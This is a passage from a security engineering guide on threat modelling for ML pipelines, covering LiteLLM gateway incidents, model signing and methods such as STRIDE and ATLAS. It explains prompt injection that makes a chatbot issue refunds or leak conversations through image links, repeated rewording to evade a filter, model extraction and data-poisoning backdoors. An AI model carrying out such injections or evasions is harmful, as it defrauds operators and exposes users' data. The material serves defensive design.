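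2. The training platform signs the fine-tuned model and its provenance record before sending them along F8.
3. An approver reviews both and signs an approval that contains the model's hash.
4. P4 checks the approval and the hash before deployment, and P5 checks the hash again before loading the file.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. The company has to sign the fine-tuned model at step 2, and the provenance record links that model to the original.

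Supporters of signing can point to several incidents that these checks would have stopped. The table applies them to the attacks described above.

| Situation | Would the checks stop it? |
|---|---|
| An attacker replaces a model in S3 with stolen MLflow credentials | Yes, if those credentials can't create a signature or an approval |
| An attacker swaps a model during upload | Yes, if the platform signs it before the upload |
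| A stranger takes over an abandoned publisher name | Yes, if the import job expects the original signer; no, if it accepts any valid signature |
| An attacker publishes a model with a hostile configuration file | No, because the attacker can sign it |
| A known publisher releases an unsafe pickle file | No |
| A model has a backdoor in its weights | No |

Signing protects well against substitution, but it doesn't show that the original model was safe. A publisher who doesn't know that its training data was poisoned will sign the backdoored model in good faith. The provenance record may not help either. The company can prove which file it downloaded, but most of the record has to come from the publisher, and the company can't prove that the publisher described the training honestly.

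A signature also stays valid after someone discovers a flaw in the model. An attacker who can't forge a signature might restore an older signed model with a known weakness, so P4 should accept only the version named in the current approval. Provenance records help by showing which of the company's models derive from a bad one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend combining such records with machine-readable warnings, so that a warning about one model reaches the models and applications built from it.

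Approvers need evidence about the model's behaviour as well as its origin. They can test whether it gives correct answers, refuses harmful requests and keeps private data out of its replies. But these tests can easily miss a backdoor like those Hu and colleagues planted, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. In case an approved model misbehaves, the company should therefore keep P5's identity as narrow as the parts table requires and have the previous model ready to restore.

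## What goes wrong at gateways and inference endpoints?

Once P4 has put an approved model into service, every customer can send text to it. The gateway (P6) and the inference server (P5) each have an endpoint, a network address where they accept requests. An attacker can attack the software behind an endpoint, which has passwords, settings and bugs like any other web server. An attacker can also send questions that make the model reveal or do something the company doesn't want. Software updates can stop attacks on the server, but they do little against hostile questions, because the model is meant to answer questions.

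### Why gateways collect keys

The gateway in the reference design holds no keys for outside services. But many companies also pay to use models from providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and their gateways need a key for each provider's account. LiteLLM is one such gateway, and it is open source. Applications send it requests in one format, and it forwards each one to the right provider, tracks the cost and logs the exchange. *Off Guard*, a Wiz study (Shriki, 2026), found LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments.

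Suppose a company has ten applications that each use four providers. Without a gateway, every application holds four provider keys, and a break-in at any application exposes all four. A gateway stores the provider keys itself and gives each application a "virtual key" that works only at the gateway. Staff can cancel a virtual key without changing the provider's account. But a break-in at the gateway exposes every provider key, every virtual key and the text of every exchange.

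The operator controls LiteLLM with a master key. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026), this key is the administrator's password, and setting it turns the login on. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway without a master key treated every visitor as an administrator.

### The example key that still worked

In February 2026 Wiz used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 3,074 LiteLLM gateways. It tested whether each accepted the example master key printed in LiteLLM's setup guide, and 294 (9.6%) did. Of these, 191 had no master key set, so any key would have worked, and the other 103 still used the example key.

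The February scan covered only gateways visible from the internet, so it didn't count gateways inside company networks that use the same key. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but Wiz thinks most were decoys or test systems, so there is no reliable current figure. February's count may include some decoys too.

Attackers look for such gateways. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports about 3,900 requests from 73 addresses to LiteLLM's administrative functions, including some that tried the example key. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports that the company's decoys received more than 2,000 requests between April and June 2026 that tried to make a gateway send out its own master key. Both figures count attempts, so they show what attackers are trying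 to do but not how often they succeed.

The master key can also give an attacker access to the cloud account. A LiteLLM administrator can create a route that forwards requests to any address, including the metadata service. The session requirement would probably have stopped the MLflow attackers, but it doesn't prevent this attack, because LiteLLM also forwards request headers chosen by the sender. In a test, Shriki used such headers to open a session and obtain cloud credentials. The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing this to a real company.

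LiteLLM has not changed this feature, because its developers assume administrators are trustworthy. Their security policy also excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as a missing master key. Anyscale defended Ray's missing login in much the same way. The argument is reasonable for operators who have read the instructions, but on 9 September LiteLLM's own guide still used the example key, with a comment below it telling operators to replace it.

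The same assumption explains a dispute over another flaw. LiteLLM let administrators add their own code to check requests, and Wiz showed that this code could run with full rights inside the gateway's container. LiteLLM rated the flaw 2.1 out of 10 because an attacker needs a highly privileged account, but anyone can get that level of access on a gateway that accepts the example key.

Even with a strong master key in place, attackers could get in through LiteLLM's separate login check for connections to tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When this check didn't recognise a token, the gateway treated it as possibly belonging to an outside service such as GitHub and opened a session anyway, so any string of characters worked. The attacker could then use any tools the company had made available to all users. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of gateways and saw attackers exploit it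 against its decoys. LiteLLM has fixed the flaw, but a team should still look for servers where two login checks apply different rules.

### What attackers took

In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins at companies running AI software. In one, the attackers most likely entered through an exposed LiteLLM gateway by combining two flaws, one that let logged-in users run commands and one that weakened the login check. They read the running gateway's settings, which contained provider keys, the master key and the database password, and used that password to copy the stored model configurations and virtual keys. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and left themselves a way back in.

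The second target was RAGFlow, a program that prepares documents and retrieves passages for a model. The attackers changed the code that saves provider keys so that it also sent them each newly entered key. Replacing the keys before cleaning the server would therefore have given the attackers the new ones, although companies normally replace keys as soon as they suspect a theft.

The third was Kestra, which runs automated workflows. The attackers bypassed its login, created a workflow and used it to read the settings of other containers on the machine. Companies often keep passwords and cloud keys in these settings. The attackers also mined cryptocurrency.

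Microsoft doesn't name the companies or say what happened to the stolen keys. Three cases are too few to establish how common such attacks are, but they show that attackers understand what a gateway holds. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a less ambitious case from June, when the security company Darktrace found someone mining cryptocurrency on a LiteLLM machine. The machine's service identity had access to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, so the intruder could also have run up charges for using those models.

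The inference server needs to be secured as carefully as the gateway in front of it. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an attack in which a malicious software package reached an inference server and, 86 seconds later, sent the credentials for the server's identity out of the cluster. The attackers exploited no software vulnerability. In the reference design, P5's credentials would let attackers read the prepared data in S2 and write false conversations to S4.

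### Did October change the picture?

On 13 October 2026, the security company Check Point published two more LiteLLM flaws. Check Point's head of AI agent security research said that anyone with an account on a vulnerable gateway could take it over (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*). One flaw was a missing permission check that let ordinary users change the gateway's configuration. The other let an attacker obtain provider keys by redirecting the gateway's outgoing requests.

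In June, Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* had already described another way for a regular user to become an administrator. Version 1.83.9, which was long out of date by October, had fixed both of Check Point's flaws. But the flaws make the February scan a poorer guide to who is at risk, because a company with a long random master key could still lose control of its gateway through one careless account holder.

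Eight days later, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM through the project's own release system. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the project's account:

1. In May, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.
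2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The tool only had to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of the whole organisation.
3. With the owner's access, the attacker stole tokens from two engineers and pointed the release system at malicious code.
4. A release normally needs approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The team had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, so the attacker could start the release as one engineer and approve it as the other.

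The relaxed rule made the attack harder to detect, but Wang accepts that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. Revoking one key, or giving the tool a narrower token, would have protected the system more than keeping the original rule.

The malicious code ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the code collected the provider keys in LiteLLM's database, passwords saved in browsers, and credentials from the metadata service. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that people or automated systems downloaded the package about 49,000 times. The number of victims is unknown, since one company's systems may download a package many times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen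 AWS credentials to see which AI models they could reach. By 26 October, no company had confirmed a breach.

Neither a strong master key nor a flawless permission system gave any protection against the October release. Checking the publisher's signature would not have helped either, because the official pipeline built and signed the malicious version. Even updating became risky, since it was the right advice on 13 October but on 21 October the newest version stole credentials.

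The malicious package was available for about an hour and three-quarters, and the container images for nearly an hour longer. A company that waits a day before installing new releases would have avoided both. But waiting is also risky, as the MLflow attacks showed. A team could delay routine updates for a few days and have someone review urgent security fixes so they can be installed sooner.

### Applications hosted on model hubs

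Many developers let a model hub run their inference server. They upload a small application that combines a model with a web page, and the hub gives it an address and a machine. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, June 2026) reports a scan of 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, and describes five classes of flaw. The table shows the main examples and where each one comes from.

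| Class | Example | Extent | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Outsiders can read an application's logs | All public applications on Hugging Face, some on Replicate | Platform |
| Access control | An access token still works after an application's name changes owner | Hugging Face as a whole | Platform |
| Access control | The password is written in the public code | 65 applications | Developer |
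| Resource reuse | A stranger can claim a deleted application's web address | 9 of the 152 websites found to embed applications | Platform |
| Resource reuse | Copied applications can carry hidden backdoors | 27 applications with backdoors | Malicious developer, with help from the platform's copying feature |
| Input validation | User text can run as a command | 1,442 suspected flaws | Developer |
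| Input validation | The application uses an outdated version of Gradio, a web-page library | 139,475 applications | Developer |
| Data leakage | Passwords or keys appear in logs | 936 suspected applications | Developer and platform |
| Covert mining | The application mines cryptocurrency at someone else's expense | 43 applications | Malicious developer |

The origins in the table are based on how each flaw works, because the study classifies some flaws inconsistently. It lists passwords in code and reused addresses as platform design problems, but elsewhere puts both under the developer's control. The platform causes reused addresses, since Hugging Face turns two different names into the same address and the developer only chose a name with a hyphen. A password in public code is the developer's mistake, although Replicate may encourage it by waiving some start-up charges for public applications.

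The two "suspected" figures come from an automated tool that raises many false alarms. Gu and colleagues checked 300 of the 1,442 suspected input flaws by hand and found that 83 were real, which suggests about 400 in total. They also checked 500 of the 936 suspected leaks and found that 94 were real, which suggests about 176 in total. The Gradio figure is the largest, at 14% of all applications, but it only shows that these applications use a Gradio version with a known flaw that can let outsiders run code. An application that never uses the faulty function may be safe.

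The leaked keys are the most useful case for a designer because the developers and Hugging Face could each think they had done their part. The developers stored their keys in the platform's settings, as Hugging Face recommends, but their code then printed the keys to a log. That would have been a minor mistake if only the developer could read the log. Hugging Face hid the log button from other users, but anyone could still get the log by requesting it directly. Neither side would have drawn this flow from the log store to the public on a diagram.

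All three platforms also let different users' requests share a container and don't clear temporary files between users. P5 serves all the reference company's customers in the same way, so a customer who took it over could read the questions others sent afterward.

### Attacks that need no flaw

Gu and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their counts because it targets the model rather than the hosting. The same is true of several other attacks that work on a fully patched server.

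| Attack | What the attacker gains | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | A copy of the model's behaviour | The endpoint answers as many chosen questions as the attacker likes |
| Membership inference | Knowledge that a particular record was in the training data | The endpoint returns probabilities as well as answers |
| Evasion | A wrong verdict from a filter or classifier | The attacker sees each result and can try again |
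| Prompt injection | Control over what the model writes | The model receives instructions and outside text together |
| Resource exhaustion | An outage or a large bill | The sender decides how much work a request causes |

Extraction is easiest to see with a simple model. Suppose a fraud filter computes a score s = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ from n facts about an order, where b and the w's are the numbers it learned. An attacker who submits all zeros gets b. Setting only x₁ to 1 gives b + w₁, which reveals w₁. Repeating this for each input reveals the whole model in n + 1 requests, or 21 for a filter with 20 inputs. If the endpoint returns only "accept" or "refuse", the attacker needs many more.

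Nobody can copy a language model this exactly from its text replies, but an attacker can collect its answers to many questions and fine-tune another model on them. The reference company started from a public model, so a competitor only needs to imitate the fine-tuning. At one question every ten seconds, collecting 50,000 answers takes about six days.

Membership inference works because models give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The public model in X2 helps the attacker here too, because it shows how probable a text x was before the company's fine-tuning. The attacker computes log p_company(x) − log p_public(x), and a large difference suggests that x was in the company's data. If x is a customer's complaint about a medical device, revealing that it was in the data breaches the customer's privacy, even if the model never repeats it. The evidence from one text is weak, since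 fine-tuning also makes similar texts more probable. The attacker can't do this calculation if the endpoint returns only text, but the model may still repeat passages it has memorised.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input until the model misclassifies it. If the company puts a filter in P6 to block abusive questions, an attacker can keep rewording one. If each version has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can make hundreds of them.

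Prompt injection is possible because instructions and outside text share the model's input. Developers can label each part and train the model to follow the labels, but the model still has to interpret them. The risk is greater when the model can use tools. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* notes that AI agents are designed to act on outside input, so instructions hidden in a request can trigger real actions.

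Ordinary requests can exhaust an endpoint's resources, as can a bug in the serving software. One customer might ask a 20-word question, while another pastes in a 500-page manual and requests a translation. Under a limit of 60 requests a minute, each counts as one request, although the translation may take thousands of times more computation. The limit should therefore be based on the amount of text going in and out.

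### When another program acts on the answer

P5 runs inside the company under the company's service identity, so developers tend to treat its replies as internal data. But a customer's question shaped the reply, and a web page the model retrieved may have shaped it too. For security purposes, the reply is no more trustworthy than the least trusted text that went into it.

This matters mainly when a program acts on the answer without a person judging it first. Suppose the company adds a refund service that acts on the chatbot's replies. The service accepts orders only from P5, which looks safe on the diagram, but it doesn't check whether the customer is owed a refund. A customer who persuades the model to write a refund order therefore gets the money, which is another confused deputy problem.

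The model's reply can also carry an attack to the customer's browser. If the chat page treats the reply as web code, an injected instruction can make the model write a script that runs in the browser. If the page loads images from any address, the instruction can make the model write an image link that points to the attacker's server and contains part of the conversation. The browser then sends that text to the attacker when it fetches the image. The reply also goes along F14 into S4, where P1 may later pick it up for training.

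A team can find these places by following F12 and F14 from P5 and listing every program that reads the model's output. Each of those programs should check what it receives as if the customer had sent it directly. The refund service should look up the order itself, confirm that it belongs to the logged-in customer, cap the amount at the price paid, and send large refunds to a member of staff. The chat page should show replies as plain text and load images only from the company's own addresses. These checks make the system somewhat less convenient, since every new action needs its own rules and the chatbot can no longer settle unusual cases alone.

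Asking a second model to judge whether a reply is safe can catch some mistakes. It shouldn't be the only check, because the second model also reads text that the attacker influenced.

### Keys, limits and logins

The simplest remedy is to prevent the gateway from starting until the operator has set a long random key. This adds a minute to setup for a developer who wants to try the software. Administrative functions should also have a separate address that only staff can reach, so that a flaw in them isn't exposed to the whole internet.

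Each client of the gateway should have its own key. Microsoft recommends giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit instead of sharing a master key. If a key leaks, staff can cancel it without interrupting everyone else, and the log shows who was using it. But somebody has to keep track of all the keys. LiteLLM's staff knew in May that they had to revoke theirs, so revocation isn't finished until someone has tried the old key and seen it fail.

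Microsoft also advises keeping provider keys in a managed secret store and out of the gateway's settings, where the attackers in August found them. This makes theft harder, but a gateway that fetches a key still has it in memory. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers have searched LiteLLM's running process for its master key. A stronger arrangement puts the provider keys in a small separate program that adds the right one to each outgoing request. An intruder in the gateway could then use the keys during the break-in but could not copy them. The company would have one more program to run and protect, and each request would take slightly longer.

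Outgoing traffic rules that let the gateway's machine contact only approved providers would also make stolen keys harder to send out. Microsoft saw attackers try several methods in turn, so the rules have to cover all of them.

Spending limits cap financial losses. If someone steals a key with a limit of $20 a day on Friday evening and staff notice on Monday morning, the company loses at most $80. But a limit in the gateway doesn't apply if an attacker steals the provider's key and uses it outside the gateway, so the company needs a second limit on the provider's account. Attackers can also easily cause an outage by using up the day's budget, which stops the chatbot for everyone who shares that budget. Separate budgets for each customer reduce this problem.

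A login makes most of these limits possible, since the gateway has to identify users before it can count their requests. It is much less useful against a patient attacker with a valid account. At 100 questions a day per account, collecting 50,000 answers takes 500 days with one account but five days with 100, and many companies offer free accounts. A login also doesn't keep out malicious code that arrived in a software update. When an instruction is hidden in a document that P1 collected from the web, the person who triggers it may be an honest customer asking an ordinary question.

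## Which methods find the threats in a design?

The three tests for a hotspot show where to look, but not what could go wrong there. For example, they mark P3 as dangerous but don't show whether stolen data, a replaced model or an outage is the greater concern. Threat modelling is the systematic search for such threats, and its methods differ mainly in where they start. An analyst can begin with the typical parts of a machine-learning system, the shapes on a data-flow diagram, recorded attacks, or the things worth protecting.

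The model registry, S3, is a good test case for all the methods because its main threats are already clear. Someone could swap an approved model or copy it. Poisoned training data could leave a backdoor in the model. If the company uses MLflow as its registry, an outsider could also steal the server's credentials, as attackers tried to do in August 2026.

### Going through the components

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic system into nine components: raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs. The analysis, from BIML, lists risks for each component and then for the system as a whole. BIML gives the total as 78. The lists contain 79 entries, 69 for the components and ten for the whole system, but one entry repeats another.

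A team applies the analysis to its own design in four steps:

1. Match each part of the design to one of the nine components.
2. Read that component's risks and decide which ones apply.
3. Do the same with the system-wide risks.
4. Choose from the remedies that BIML suggests after each component's list.

S3 most closely matches "model", which has five risks. The most useful is that a reused model may be a Trojan, a damaged version of the one the company wanted. This applies to the public model that P3 adapts and saves in S3. Another risk is improper re-use, which would cover a colleague who takes the support chatbot's model from the registry to screen job applicants. A model can also reveal its training data, so anyone who can read S3 might learn something about customers.

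The other two risks are less helpful here. One concerns how loosely a model generalises from its examples, which is for the people who train it to address. The other is theft, but BIML describes a thief who watches the model's answers, whereas a thief with access to S3 would copy the model file.

The system-wide list adds malicious insiders and tampering with data between distributed components, which fit F8 and F9. BIML's analysis doesn't cover the approval status, because "model" in its diagram means the trained model, not the place that stores it. McGraw and colleagues chose to mostly ignore attacks on infrastructure when they classified known attacks. A team that used only this analysis would have had little warning of the MLflow attack beyond a general reminder to protect hosted servers.

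Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* criticises the list for overlaps, such as separate entries for data confidentiality and data storage, and for mixing attacks with mistakes and consequences. It also points out that BIML analysed components but not the flows between them. The post concludes that the 78 risks work more like a library than a checklist. The trial on S3 supports this. The list suggests threats that a security engineer might not think of, such as improper re-use, but the team can't tell from it when the search is complete.

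### Asking six questions of each element

Microsoft's STRIDE is a checklist of six types of threat. Spoofing means posing as someone else, and tampering means changing data. Repudiation means denying that one took an action when nobody can prove it. Information disclosure means leaking data, denial of service means causing an outage, and elevation of privilege means gaining rights one should not have.

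Some threats apply only to certain parts of a diagram, so analysts often use a chart that shows which threats apply to each kind of element.

| Element | Threats to consider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation | The company can't control it but must know who it is and what it did |
| Process | All six | It has an identity, handles data and acts on requests |
| Store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service; also repudiation if it keeps records of who did what | It holds data but does not act |
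| Flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | It only carries data |

S3 gets four questions because it is a store whose approval history records who did what. Can someone swap a model or change its status? Can someone copy a model? Can someone delete the models so that P4 has nothing to deploy? Can an approver erase the evidence that they approved a bad version? F8 and F9 add three questions each, for a total of ten.

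None of the ten questions leads directly to the August attack on the server's credentials. If the team draws MLflow as a process with a store behind it, the process adds six questions and the connection between the two adds three, for a total of 19. One of these is whether an outsider can gain the server's rights. The team therefore finds this threat with STRIDE only if it knows, when drawing the diagram, that the registry is a running program.

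Ordinary STRIDE also handles poisoning badly. A website owner can plant a misleading document that P1 then collects. Every part of the system works as intended and nobody tampers with S3, but the model in S3 may end up with a backdoor. Two separate frameworks, both called STRIDE-AI, adapt the checklist to machine learning.

The older method, Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI*, redefines the security property that each STRIDE threat violates. For each asset (anything worth protecting), the analyst chooses the properties it must have, looks up the threats that violate them, and draws a tree of the conditions that would make each threat possible.

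Mauri and Damiani tried this on a system that predicts equipment failures for a European renewable-energy company. Devices at the power stations signed their measurements, which let the analysts rule out false measurements from elsewhere. But the company added the training labels later on its own platform, so the signatures did not protect the labels from tampering. Giving each way of tampering its own branch in the tree makes such gaps easier to see.

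Their asset closest to S3 is the model's parameters and settings. They gave it two properties, integrity and non-repudiation, and therefore two threats, tampering and repudiation. A team that copied this profile would not check whether someone could steal or delete the model. The reference company fine-tunes on customers' conversations, so S3 needs confidentiality too.

Under their definition, confidentiality requires more than file permissions. Suppose a company trains a model F on a dataset that contains a customer's record e, then trains a second model, F′, on the same dataset with e replaced by a random record. F is confidential if someone who observes it can infer no more about e than someone who observes F′. For S3, this raises the question of what colleagues with permission to use a model could learn about individual customers.

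Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, changed the threats themselves. The table compares both versions with the original meanings.

| Threat | Original meaning, applied to S3 | Property in Mauri and Damiani | New meaning in Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as P3 and saves a model | An output verifiably comes from the model | Impersonating a trusted model |
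| Tampering | Someone swaps an approved file | No unauthorised party changes or adds to the information used | Poisoning the data or the model |
| Repudiation | An approver denies approving a version | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Losing track of where outputs came from |
| Information disclosure | Someone copies a model | Using the model reveals only its input and output | Recovering training data by querying the model |
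| Denial of service | Someone deletes the models | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from noise | Exhausting computing resources |
| Elevation of privilege | A user gains the server's rights | Only authorised parties can send inputs and receive outputs | Getting past the model's safety training |

The new meanings add poisoning to the checklist, but most of them fit the inference server better than the registry. They miss someone who copies a file from S3 without querying the model, and they miss the MLflow attackers, who didn't need to get past the model's safety training. A team should add the new meanings to the original ones, because replacing the originals would lose both threats. Mauri and Damiani's integrity property has a different gap. It forbids additions by unauthorised parties, but customers and websites add data every day with the company's permission.

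### Looking up known attacks

An analyst can also start with attacks that others have recorded. ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American research organisation MITRE, groups them by tactics and techniques. Tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques are ways to achieve those aims. For each step of a recorded attack, the analyst looks for a weakness in the design that would allow it. If every step is possible, the team has to deal with the attack.

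An attack on S3 like the one in August would begin with reconnaissance, when the attacker finds an MLflow server on the internet. The attacker would then move to resource development, setting up a web address that redirects the server's message. The attack could end with exfiltration, such as copying models, or with impact, such as replacing a model. Restricting who can connect to S3 would stop an outsider near the start.

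ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in version 5.0.0. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, version 5.1.0 had 84 techniques and 42 case studies by November 2025, and version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026. Cunningham (2026) describes a further expansion, published by May. A team should note which version it used and check later ones for new techniques. ATLAS also grades the evidence behind each technique, which helps a team separate laboratory results from attacks on real companies. "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

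OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, keeps shorter lists. Its machine-learning list dates from 2023. The 2025 release of its separate list for language models starts with prompt injection. The reference company needs both lists because it trains a model and runs a chatbot. OpenSSF mapped the machine-learning list to its nine lifecycle stages.

| Stage | Threats |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | All ten |
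| Data engineering | Data poisoning, supply-chain attack, model skewing |
| Experimentation | Supply-chain attack, transfer-learning attack, model poisoning |
| Pipeline development and testing | Data poisoning, supply-chain attack, model poisoning |
| Continuous integration (automatic building and testing) | Supply-chain attack |
| Continuous deployment | Supply-chain attack, model poisoning |
| Continuous training | Data poisoning, supply-chain attack, model skewing, model poisoning |
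| Model serving | Input manipulation, model inversion, membership inference, model theft, supply-chain attack, output integrity attack |
| Monitoring | Input manipulation, data poisoning, model skewing, output integrity attack |

Model skewing means shifting a model's behaviour with unrepresentative data, and a transfer-learning attack hides a backdoor in a model that others will fine-tune.

Because S3 sits between training and deployment, it has no stage of its own, and its threats are spread over several rows. Under deployment, OpenSSF describes an attacker who gets into the model repository and replaces a model. Under continuous training, an insider alters the stored weights just before the next round. Under serving, an insider swaps a verified model just before it goes into production. If a team gave each of these stages to a different department, each department could assume that another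 one protects the registry.

The supply-chain entry appears in eight of the nine stages, so it doesn't help much in deciding where to put a check. Model theft appears only under planning and serving, although someone could also steal the model file from S3 before deployment.

Other work has tried to combine the catalogues. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) maps attack techniques and remedies to the phases of a machine-learning pipeline, with examples from security exercises and real incidents. *MLOps Security Benchmark* (2026), a blog post, applies OWASP's two lists and ATLAS to a pipeline that includes MLflow.

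The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, planned a similar document for 2025, a threat model of a machine-learning pipeline (*Industry Leadership*). But its *MLOps Threat Model* was still a draft, open for comment until 17 April 2026, and a final version doesn't seem to have followed. The newest general catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is also a draft, from the US standards institute NIST. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by lifecycle stage. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary, so a team can use it to name threats consistently but still needs a procedure for finding them.

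None of these catalogues lists mistakes peculiar to one design, such as P3 and P5 sharing an identity. An analyst can find the threat of a replaced model in a catalogue, but has to work out from the company's own permissions that the inference server could replace the model.

### Starting from what an attacker could do to each asset

Three researchers at the chip maker Intel start at the opposite end. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, sort the things worth protecting into eight types of asset:

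- inputs
- outputs
- details about outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters
- criteria for validation or monitoring
- results of validation or monitoring
- hyperparameters, the settings that people choose for the model, its data or its training

The analyst then writes down what an attacker could do to each asset. Security engineers usually ask whether an attacker can read, change or block it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide reading and changing into four grades each, which gives nine capabilities when blocking is included.

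| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example at S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | Copy a model |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | See a model's settings but not its weights |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer something from its use | Question the chatbot to learn how the model behaves |
| Monitor | See whether and how often something uses it | See when P4 fetches a new version |
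| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part | Replace a model |
| Make limited changes | Change some of it, or only in certain ways | Edit one configuration file |
| Influence | Affect it indirectly | Plant documents that alter the next model |
| Contribute | Add to it without reading it | Upload a new version without seeing the others |
| Withhold | Prevent access | Delete the models |

An attacker's capability usually weakens as it spreads. Control over one component gives less control over the whole, and control over one asset gives only indirect control over another that depends on it. The paper illustrates the first rule with a dataset D that combines D₁, which an attacker controls, and D₂, which comes from a source the company can trust. People inspect the data while they label it, so the attacker's changes must look harmless.

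1. Over D₁, the attacker can make limited changes, because obvious ones would fail the inspection.
2. Over D₂, the attacker has no capability and can't even read it.
3. Over the whole dataset D, the attacker can contribute.
4. Over a model trained on D, by the second rule, the attacker has influence.

In the reference design, that model goes into the registry (S3). The attacker has some influence over the registry's contents without connecting to it, and no permission on S3 would prevent this.

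The analyst then compares these capabilities with the minimum that each known attack requires. For a backdoor attack, the attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and later make limited changes to the model's inputs to insert the trigger. An outsider could meet the first requirement through a website in X1 and the second by asking the chatbot a question as a customer. The attack is therefore possible in principle without a break-in, although the attacker would still need enough poisoned documents.

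The rules are less exact than they look. Elsewhere in the paper, arbitrary changes to part of the raw data count as limited changes to the dataset. By that reasoning, a supplier who can edit D₁ can make limited changes to D, not just contribute to it. The difference matters because a supplier who can only add documents can't replace a correct manual with a false one. A team should write the concrete action beside the label, such as "can add documents but not delete them".

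The paper also assumes that an attacker who can freely change an asset can read it. P3, however, needs permission to write to S3 but not to read from it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues made these assumptions deliberately cautious so that analysts must justify ruling out a capability.

When a company uses a model from an outside supplier, it can't inspect the supplier's systems, so it writes down what it assumes an attacker could have done there and why. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept the supplier's reputation, the model's widespread use and records of its origin as reasons to trust it more. Widespread use is the weakest of these reasons, since a malicious Hugging Face repository has had many downloads.

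Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call their approach bottom-up and the use of ATLAS top-down. In top-down analysis, the analyst searches the whole design for ways to carry out one attack, then repeats the search for the next. In bottom-up analysis, the analyst records the capabilities once and compares every new attack with the same list. The bottom-up approach saves work as catalogues grow, and it lets cloud engineers contribute without knowing much about attacks on models. For example, an engineer can record that a stolen credential allows changes to S3 without knowing what a backdoor is. The bottom-up approach still needs a catalogue of attacks to compare with, so the two work well together.

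The method depends on which weaknesses the team already knows about. If nobody has noticed that MLflow can leak its credentials, no capability for it appears on the list. S3's approval status also fits none of the eight types well. The nearest are the validation criteria and results, but the paper's examples of criteria repeat its examples of inputs, apparently by mistake. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* also begins with assets, but it includes users' trust and the correctness of answers, which the eight types leave out.

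The published matching procedure can also report attacks that no single person could carry out, because it checks each requirement separately. Suppose only an employee could change the training data and only a customer could send the trigger. The procedure would still report the attack, even if the two never met. To avoid this, the team has to record who could gain each capability, as the paper advises.

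### What each method finds at the registry

| Threat to S3 | BIML's components | STRIDE by element | Catalogues | Assets and capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps an approved model | Partly, through insiders and tampering between components | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the team knows a way to change S3 |
| Someone copies the model file | No, only theft by watching answers | Yes | Partly, since OpenSSF puts theft under planning and serving | Yes, if the team knows a way to read S3 |
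| Poisoned data leaves a backdoor in the model | Yes, under datasets | Only with an AI version | Yes | Yes |
| The registry server reveals its credentials | Only a general reminder about hosting | Only if the diagram shows a process | Only as a general software weakness | Only if the team already knows of the flaw |

The methods cover the last row least well, although it describes the attack that happened. STRIDE comes closest to finding that attack because the team using it examines the server's rights even if nobody knows of a flaw in MLflow. It is therefore the best starting point for S3, provided the diagram shows which parts are running programs. The team can then use a catalogue to check for poisoning and other attacks specific to machine learning.

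### Likelihood times impact

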